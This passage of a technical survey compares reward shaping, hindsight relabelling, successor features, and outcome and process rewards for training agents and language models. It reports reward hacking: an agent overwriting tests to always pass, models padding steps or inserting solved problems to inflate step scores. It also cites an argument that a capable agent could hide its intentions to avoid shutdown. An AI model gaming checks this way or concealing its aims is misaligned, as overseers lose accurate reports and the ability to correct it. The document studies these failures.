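After the agent trains on a red cross, a red diamond already scores 0.5 because it is red, so the scores for its two features need to rise by only 0.25 each. If the agent must then choose between a blue cross and a blue diamond, it will favour the cross, even though it last trained on a diamond. Reversing the training order reverses the preference.

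Brown and Young's full model lets some features grow faster than others and lets training on one feature change the score of another. Once fitted to the data, it predicted the preferred object from an agent's training history 87.71% of the time, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate as the full model, at 87.10%, so order had a real but small effect overall.

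The study used one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training sequence, so some of its findings may not hold elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite preference between colour and shape. After they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces that choice to the colour channel through which the agent happened to detect the object, a detail that a designer would hardly think of as part of the specification.

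None of these agents received a goal as an input, so they provide only indirect evidence about training on many goals. But the same ambiguity can arise there. Suppose an agent trains with pictures of red crosses and blue diamonds as goals, then receives a picture of a red diamond. It could head for something red or something diamond-shaped, and either would be consistent with its training.

### A test of success can be wrong too

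So far the success predicate has been correct, but a person writes it and can leave things out. In the robot tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the predicate depends only on the object's position. In the pushing task, the tolerance is 7 cm and the box is 5 cm wide, so the box could pass while lying entirely outside the spot it was supposed to occupy.

In the sliding task, the tolerance was 20 cm and the targets came from a 60 × 60 cm square, so a policy that ignored the target and always stopped the puck in the middle of the square would succeed about 35% of the time. The trained agents did far better, but a success rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

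The predicate also ignores which way up the box lands, how hard the arm hits it and what else the arm knocks over. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention that their agent moved the box by a mixture of pushing and rolling, which is fine for a plain box but would spill an open cup of coffee. Relabelling would extend the mistake to every goal, since an episode that spills the coffee still counts as a success for wherever the cup ends up. This would meet the only formal requirement on the mapping from states to goals, which is that each state satisfies the goal it is mapped to.

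Potential-based shaping doesn't fix this either. If the sparse reward comes from the same predicate, shaping leaves the same policies optimal, including those that spill the coffee.

A faulty predicate can also reward cheating. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of an agent that earns points when the code it writes passes a set of tests. The agent can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

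### Finding the faults

The table lists the main faults with a check that can reveal each one.

| Fault | Cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent collects bonuses instead of finishing the task | The added reward isn't potential-based | Compare the bonuses on routes with the same start, end and length |
| The agent prefers a bad ending | The potential isn't 0 wherever an episode can end | Inspect the potential at every possible ending, including time-outs |
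| Training gets stuck or causes accidents although the shaping is sound | The potential misdirects early learning | Count loops and accidents during training, and score agents by the task's own reward |
| The agent competently pursues the wrong outcome | Several rules fit the training goals | Test situations in which those rules lead to different behaviour |
| The agent passes the test of success in an unwanted way | The success predicate leaves something out | Watch episodes that count as successes |

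A designer can carry out the first two checks on paper, but the others require watching an agent. Poor performance in a new situation is not enough to show goal misgeneralisation, because the situation may simply be harder. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents do on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute lead to the same behaviour, and how well they achieve the substitute where the two differ. If agents do well on both measures but poorly on the intended goal, misgeneralisation is the likely explanation. Both measures require the designer to think of the substitute beforehand, which is the hard part.

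In practice, designers usually train an agent, see what it does and change the reward or the training environment if they don't like it. Byrnes thinks this is a good approach for now but argues that it will eventually fail, because an agent that is good enough at planning could anticipate that its programmers might shut it down or change it, and hide its intentions until it was too late to correct them. The grid-world and robot-arm agents described here are far too limited to do this.

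### What each side can answer

One argument for shaping is that a designer can inspect the reward for faults before training, and the potential-based form comes with a proof that holds for any potential and any dynamics. Nobody has a comparable proof about what a network will do with an untrained goal. This argument is strongest for short, hand-written rewards. It is much weaker when a language model writes a long reward function, or when a neural network produces the bonus and there is no readable formula to inspect. The proof also doesn't rule out misgeneralisation, since a network may still behave suboptimally in situations not covered in training.

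Defenders of training on many goals can reply that it provides variety, the best-known remedy for misgeneralisation. If the coin's position had been the goal and had varied from level to level, running to the right would have failed during training. They can also argue, as Andrychowicz and colleagues do, that a shaped reward often differs from the test the designer uses to judge the agent, whereas their own agents learn from that test.

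It is hard to know what to vary, and by how much. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Better training can't remove both kinds of fault at once. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a trade-off between fitting an agent's motivations to the reward too closely and too loosely. A close fit leads the agent to exploit any errors in the reward, while a loose fit makes its behaviour depend more on the order in which it learned things and how it generalises to new cases. A designer who trusts the success predicate can train for longer and on more goals, but if the predicate doesn't check for spilled coffee, the extra training may only reinforce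 behaviour that spills it.

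## Which tasks each method can be applied to

Reward shaping can in principle be applied to any task with a reward, because every such task has an optimal value function that could serve as the potential, but nobody has that function before training. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that every problem has a reward that would make it easy, but they say that designing this reward takes a lot of knowledge of the problem and may sometimes be hardly easier than programming the behaviour by hand. The designer also has to repeat this work for each new task.

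Hindsight relabelling needs no measure of progress, but all the goals must share the same dynamics. The designer must also be able to compute the reward for any step under any goal and identify which goal a state achieves. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this last requirement as "not very restrictive", which is true when the goal is a position for a box. Failed attempts must also achieve something related to the target, which is just as important but isn't included in their formal conditions.

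### Six tasks

Moving a box to a target meets all these requirements once the arm starts touching the box, because pushing the box to the wrong place helps the arm learn to push it to the right one. Shaping can also be used if the potential guides the arm to the box as well as the box to the target.

Suppose an agent has to open a lock with a four-digit code that it doesn't know. A wrong guess leaves the lock closed, so the attempt achieves no outcome worth learning to reach. The designer could define the goals as codes, so that typing 4071 achieves the goal "4071". This satisfies every formal condition, and the agent would soon learn to type any code it receives. But nobody can give it the right code, and practising wrong ones doesn't reveal it.

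Shaping does no better unless the lock reveals partial information about the code. If it clicked once for each correct digit, the agent could find each digit separately, needing at most 37 guesses in total instead of up to 10,000. Without the clicks, designing a useful potential requires already knowing the code, which makes the search unnecessary.

Hindsight relabelling is hard to apply directly to tasks with no final state to reach, such as keeping a machine running. "The machine is running" is true from the start, so using it as an achieved goal teaches the agent nothing about what causes breakdowns. Sometimes the designer can rewrite the task as holding a quantity steady, for example keeping the temperature near a chosen value, with a reward of −1 for every step when it is too far from that value. Relabelling then works, provided that the episode doesn't end when the temperature first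 reaches the chosen value. Otherwise an episode that passes 60 degrees on its way to overheating would count as a success for the goal of 60 degrees.

Shaping suits this task better. The potential can measure how far the machine is from breaking down, just as a designer might use the pole's angle in a pole-balancing task. The guarantee requires γ to be below 1, because a machine that should never stop has no final state. Rare success is also less of a problem, because an untrained agent will often break the machine and so get plenty of feedback.

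Relabelling is hard to apply to tasks where the agent must avoid an event, because the last state of an episode doesn't show whether the event happened along the way. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to reach goals without entering a circular danger zone. Ordinary relabelling would treat an episode that passed through the zone as a good example of how to reach the place where it ended. Their method, which learns to imitate relabelled episodes, instead marked every action that led into the zone as a failure for both the original and the relabelled goal.

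They then tested the agents without enforcing the rule. Almost all versions of their method reached the goals accurately and avoided the core of the zone. The agents trained with HER, which could learn the rule only through penalties in the reward, either still entered the core or avoided it by staying far from their goals.

A designer can't use a shaping potential to forbid anything. Suppose a danger zone has a potential of −5, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.98. Stepping into the zone adds −4.9 to the reward. Stepping out on the next move adds 5, which is discounted to 4.9, so the two cancel and the return from a short cut through the zone is unchanged. To forbid the short cut, the designer has to add a penalty to the task's own reward. A potential can then help the agent learn to stay away sooner.

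Tasks whose steps must be done in order raise a similar problem. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent crossing a square from the bottom left to the top right had to go through the top left corner, and return trips had to go through the bottom right. The HER agents received a penalty on every step of a trip that broke this rule. The researchers also had to apply the penalty to the relabelled copies, because HER would otherwise have counted a short cut as a success for its own endpoint. These agents still didn't solve the task reliably. The method that discarded relabelled short cuts and treated whole trips that broke the rule as failures did better.

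The difficulty arises because the agent's position doesn't show whether it has visited the corner. If the designer adds that fact to the state and the goal, a direct trip correctly counts as reaching the top right without the visit. The formal conditions then hold again, but the agent may rarely visit the corner in its early failed attempts. Shaping has an advantage here because a potential can reward each finished stage, as in the flags task.

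Finally, some tasks require a trade-off. A delivery robot that should deliver many parcels and use little battery has no state that counts as success. The designer could set a goal such as delivering three parcels with at most four units of charge, but delivering two parcels with one unit might be better and would not meet that goal. Shaping can be applied to these tasks because its guarantee holds for any reward. However, the best potential depends on how the reward weights deliveries against battery use, so a designer who changes the weights may need a new potential.

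### Changing what counts

*Successor features* let an agent deal with a new balance without further training. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, start from the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ(s, a, s')·w

Here φ is a list of numbers that record events in the step, such as picking up an object or knocking into something, and w is a list of weights that express how desirable each event is. (This φ has nothing to do with the embedding network of the UVFA.) The successor features ψ of an action are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows a given policy:

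ψ(s, a) = the expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Because the weights w are the same at every step, the agent can apply them after summing the features. This gives Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w, where ψ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of features. The agent learns ψ with ordinary methods such as Q-learning, using each feature in place of a reward.

Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction, γ is 0.9, and the features are parcels delivered and units of battery used. Going left uses one unit and delivers one parcel immediately. Going right takes two steps that use two units each, and delivers three parcels on the second step. The successor features for going right are therefore 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 parcels and 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 units.

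| Route | Parcels | Battery | Value if a unit costs 0.1 | Value if a unit costs 0.5 | Value if a unit costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.32 | 0.8 | −1.1 |

The robot can fill in a new column for any value placed on battery use without making another trip. It should go right if a unit of battery is worth less than about 0.61 parcels, and left if it is worth more.

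The successor features describe particular policies, and the best policy for new weights may be one that the robot has never learned. Borsa and colleagues use a rule called *generalised policy improvement*, which evaluates every stored policy under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the successor features are accurate, the result is provably at least as good as every stored policy, but it may still fall short of the best possible policy. Suppose a third route, through a door, suits the new weights perfectly, but every stored policy turns back at that door. The successor features for heading that way then include turning back, so the robot won't take the route.

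Borsa and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss that grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights covered, and with the errors in the successor features. Their network takes a description of the policy as an input, so it can estimate successor features for policies outside the training set. This combines two kinds of generalisation. A UVFA that receives the weights as input relies on values changing smoothly with the weights, whereas successor features rely on the form of the reward and work even when stored in a table.

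Successor features still need a designer to choose the features or a way of learning them, and the reward has to be at least approximately a weighted sum of those features. A bonus for delivering a parcel on a low battery, for example, needs its own feature. The method is awkward for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, because an exact version needs a separate feature for each possible goal. A task with thirteen-bit goals would need 8,192 features. Rare success also remains a problem. If a robot has never delivered a parcel, it can't learn from its experience which actions lead to a delivery, however large the reward.

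Relabelling can be extended to more tasks in a similar way. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* replaces the achieved goal with a reward function under which the recorded behaviour looks good. One version of the method compares an episode with other recorded episodes under each candidate reward function and picks the function under which the episode ranks highest. Picking the function that gives the episode the highest total isn't enough, because some functions give high totals to every episode. In the example, the trip to the left earns 0.9 when the penalty for battery use is low and 0 when it is high, but it is the better choice only when the penalty is high.

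Relabelling old data with a different reward function doesn't require a yes-or-no test of success, so it can be applied to tasks that involve trade-offs. The designer still has to supply a family of reward functions that can all be computed on old data, and at least one of them has to make the failed behaviour useful. For example, if the task is to guess a password and the reward functions differ only in how much they penalise each guess, relabelling a wrong guess doesn't make it useful.

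### Goals in words

Goals written in ordinary language can express many of the tasks that goals defined as positions can't. A run through the danger zone could be relabelled as an example of "reach the far corner by crossing the zone", which is accurate and doesn't train the agent to take that route when it has to avoid the zone. However, no formula can compute the achieved goal, so Xu and colleagues needed a vision-language model to infer it.

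*AgentHER* (2026) applies relabelling to language models that work as agents, for example by using tools to carry out a written request. When a run fails, the system writes a new request that the run would have fulfilled. An agent that looked for a flight under $300 and found one for $340 might become an example of finding a flight under $350. The new request is valid only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two language models acting as judges are each sufficiently confident that the run fulfils it. The system discards runs for which it finds no valid request and uses the rest as training examples.

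The second judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, both will accept 1% of them if their errors are independent and 10% if their errors are identical. Even a correct request may be useless, such as "open a website" for an agent that opened one and then gave up.

### One reward for the final answer

Many of the same questions arise when developers train language models on problems with checkable answers. The problem is part of the input, like a goal, and an automatic check of the answer replaces the success predicate. The state is the text so far, and each action adds to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes *outcome rewards*, which score only the final answer, from *process rewards*, which score the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a checker exists, but they are sparse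 and don't show which step caused a failure.

The best-known demonstration of outcome rewards comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic without first showing it worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training method, GRPO, gave each one the score

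A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Ignoring the format reward, if one response in 16 is correct, that response scores about 3.87 and the others about −0.26, so training makes the correct one more likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and it checked its own work and tried alternative approaches more often, although none of this was directly rewarded.

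This success depended on a strong starting point. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at 0.01% the chance is only 0.16%. DeepSeek-AI found that two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on the AIME. However, a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after similar training, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally trained counterpart, so size alone wasn't decisive. Unlike the bit-flipping agent, these models start with knowledge from a vast amount of text, which makes sparse rewards a much milder problem for them than for an untrained network.

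### Rewards for intermediate steps

A *process reward model*, a network that scores each step, is hard to apply to general reasoning, although it seems a natural remedy when correct answers are rare. DeepSeek-AI tried one and gave it up. Single steps are hard to define and check, human labels don't scale, and automatic labels may be poor. A learned scorer also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power. DeepSeek-AI still found such models useful for choosing among finished responses, and warned that its failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

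*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the success rate of a second model, the *prover*, rather than by whether the step is mathematically correct. The prover tries to finish the solution many times from before the step and many times from after it. A hypothetical example shows this for two attempts at a problem that the prover solves 20% of the time from the start.

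| Step | Good attempt: prover's success rate after the step | Progress | Bad attempt: prover's success rate after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 50% | +0.3 | 50% | +0.3 |
| Restates the question | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Solves the equation | 90% | +0.4 | 10% | −0.4 |
| Gives the answer | 100% | +0.1 | 0% | −0.1 |

An outcome reward would discourage every step of the bad attempt, including the correct equation. The progress reward encourages the equation in both attempts and penalises the mistake.

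The prover's success rate acts as a potential here, with γ = 1, and Setlur and colleagues themselves draw on the work of Ng and colleagues. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate success rates cancel, leaving the final result minus the initial success rate of 20%. The total is 0.8 for the good attempt and −0.2 for the bad one, so the totals rank attempts exactly as checking the final answer does.

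But the two methods differ in the training update. Potential-based shaping has no effect on the expected update of a basic policy-gradient method, because later bonuses cancel earlier ones. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own progress, not that of later steps, so their reward can change what the model learns. For the same reason, the proof that potential-based shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged doesn't cover their method.

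The choice of prover matters a great deal. If the model acts as its own prover, the update is equivalent to using the outcome reward alone. A prover that is too weak fails after every step, and one that is too strong succeeds after every step, so neither can tell good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues often use a prover that makes K attempts with the original model and keeps the best. If the model succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability

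1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose q is 50% after a good step and 20% after a bad one. With K = 4, the prover's success rates are about 94% and 59%, so the gap grows slightly, from 30 to about 35 percentage points. With K = 32, both rates are above 99.9%, and the gap almost disappears.

In experiments with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards improved accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone. They also matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with about a sixth as much training data. Earlier automatic process rewards had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2%. The smaller model was the best prover for both models, so a prover doesn't have to be better than the model it helps.

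Setlur and colleagues also tested a task much like the password, in which a model had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols. Learning was about ten times more efficient with progress rewards than with the outcome reward. But the prover was a hand-written procedure that could produce the hidden sequence with adjustable reliability, so it supplied the same kind of information as the clicking lock. The experiment shows how valuable that information is, but not how to get it when nobody knows the answer.

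### How models exploit step rewards

Process rewards can fail in the same way as the bicycle agent's reward. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's success rate instead of the change in it, the model learned to begin every response with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating the question doesn't lower the prover's chance of success, so in the example above it would earn 0.5 without making any progress.

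*ScalePRM* (2025) describes other exploits of rewards that come from a model reading the whole response. Some models added an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and received a perfect score for it while their accuracy on the real task fell to nearly zero. Others padded their solutions with trivial correct steps. Adding six such steps to a solution with three correct steps out of four raises its step score from 0.75 to 0.9. A different version of the reward led models to write the entire solution as one step, which could then score one out of one.

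*Stop Summation* (2025) reports similar cases, including responses with a single enormous step and responses with no real steps. Adding a check of the final answer helped, but training still collapsed after 365 updates when the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards.

One approach is to limit how far step scores can offset the final result. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step scores can favour fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Its method compares step scores only among responses with the same outcome, whether correct or wrong. The scores can then rank wrong responses against each other without making them as a group look better than correct ones.

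*SHAPE* (2026) uses potential-based shaping, with a potential estimated for each stage of a solution. It gives more credit for a breakthrough from a confused starting point than for a small refinement near the end. The paper reports better results on several benchmarks with considerably fewer tokens. The method's discount factor depends on length, but the original theorem uses one fixed γ for both the bonus and the task, so a factor that varies with length needs its own justification.

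A program can estimate the success rate partway through a language model's solution by restoring the text exactly and letting a model continue from there as often as necessary. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a physical robot can't return to an arbitrary state at will, which rules out most of these methods for robots.

### When every attempt fails

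*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) provides the closest comparison between step rewards and carry-over in language models. Prakash and Buvanesh gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the graph had ten branches, each ten nodes long. The untrained model never produced a correct path.

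Outcome rewards alone failed, as expected. Two methods that score individual steps, including the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, also failed, as did a method that encourages varied responses. The step scores came from the success rates of further attempts, which are all zero when every attempt fails. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0)^K, which is 0 for any K.

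Prakash and Buvanesh then used provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard problems. These provers gave a usable signal for at least about half of the steps, but the model still failed and often repeated the same characters until it ran out of space. The researchers suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model being trained.

Training with the plain outcome reward worked when half of the problems were made easier, with five branches of five nodes each. The model eventually learned to solve the hard problems too. The weaker of the two provers is even more direct evidence that learning carries over from easier problems to harder ones, because it had trained only on the easier graphs.

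Some easy problems did not help. When the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training problems and none of the hard half. The useful graphs were easier versions of the whole search, while the others could also be solved by a shortcut. The same ambiguity arises with the bit-flipping agent that always sets the first bit to 0.

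The comparison covers one small model and one puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods. These versions all solved an easier graph on which the model started with about 20% success, so they weren't simply broken. The results provide little evidence about process rewards for problems that a model can sometimes solve.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that partial credit can help a model learn some programming puzzles on which it otherwise makes no progress. The model was first rewarded for the share of tests its program passed, then for passing all of them. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed them all. Training on related puzzles was also unreliable. One intermediate family led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, while another of similar difficulty led to very little.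 A practical advantage of partial credit is that it doesn't require finding a suitable family first.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026), a large study, suggests that training with outcome rewards usually carries over only slightly to problems beyond a model's reach. Yang compared 20 published models trained with outcome rewards to their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Yang divided each improvement into three parts: finishing before the length limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts.

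After subtracting the same measure in the opposite direction, this last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five of these solutions (3.5%) held up on closer examination. Under tight limits, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. On one group of problems, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44% under a tight limit, but the starting models reached 80% with a much higher limit.

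In a smaller experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems. When the model almost never solved a problem, rewards raised its success rate on that problem only after it had produced a correct solution to it. Giving the model the physical set-up helped during training, but Yang couldn't show that it improved performance on new problems more than plain training did.

This may be consistent with the graph experiment. One search procedure solves every star graph, but a physics problem first requires the right principle, and practice on one problem may not teach the principle needed for another. Yang's models also had at most 32 billion parameters, and other researchers have reported that longer training increases the number of problems a model can solve.

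### Where problems differ from goals

Training on many problems resembles training on many goals because one network handles all of them, and an easy problem can teach a procedure that also solves a hard one. But wrong answers are usually harder to relabel as successes. A box in the wrong place can be relabelled because it is in the right place for some other target. If a model answers 17 to a question about triangles, many other questions have the answer 17, but the model's reasoning is unlikely to solve any of them correctly.

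Programs are an intermediate case. Running a program that fails its tests still shows what it does, so a system could write a new specification that the program meets, though that specification may not interest anyone. For mathematics, someone has to find a problem that the faulty reasoning solves and check every step, which raises the same difficulties as process rewards.

Many requests to a language model have no automatic check. DeepSeek-AI used learned reward models for general helpfulness, but limited that part of the training to the last 400 steps of the final stage because longer training could lead to reward hacking. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether training on checkable problems could replace learned rewards, using fairly small models that answered without extended reasoning. Training on chat requests with a learned reward model improved mathematics and programming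 nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Training with a checker also helped with open-ended requests, but that benefit soon levelled off, whatever prompts the researchers used. Further gains required a reward model and were larger when the training prompts were more open-ended.
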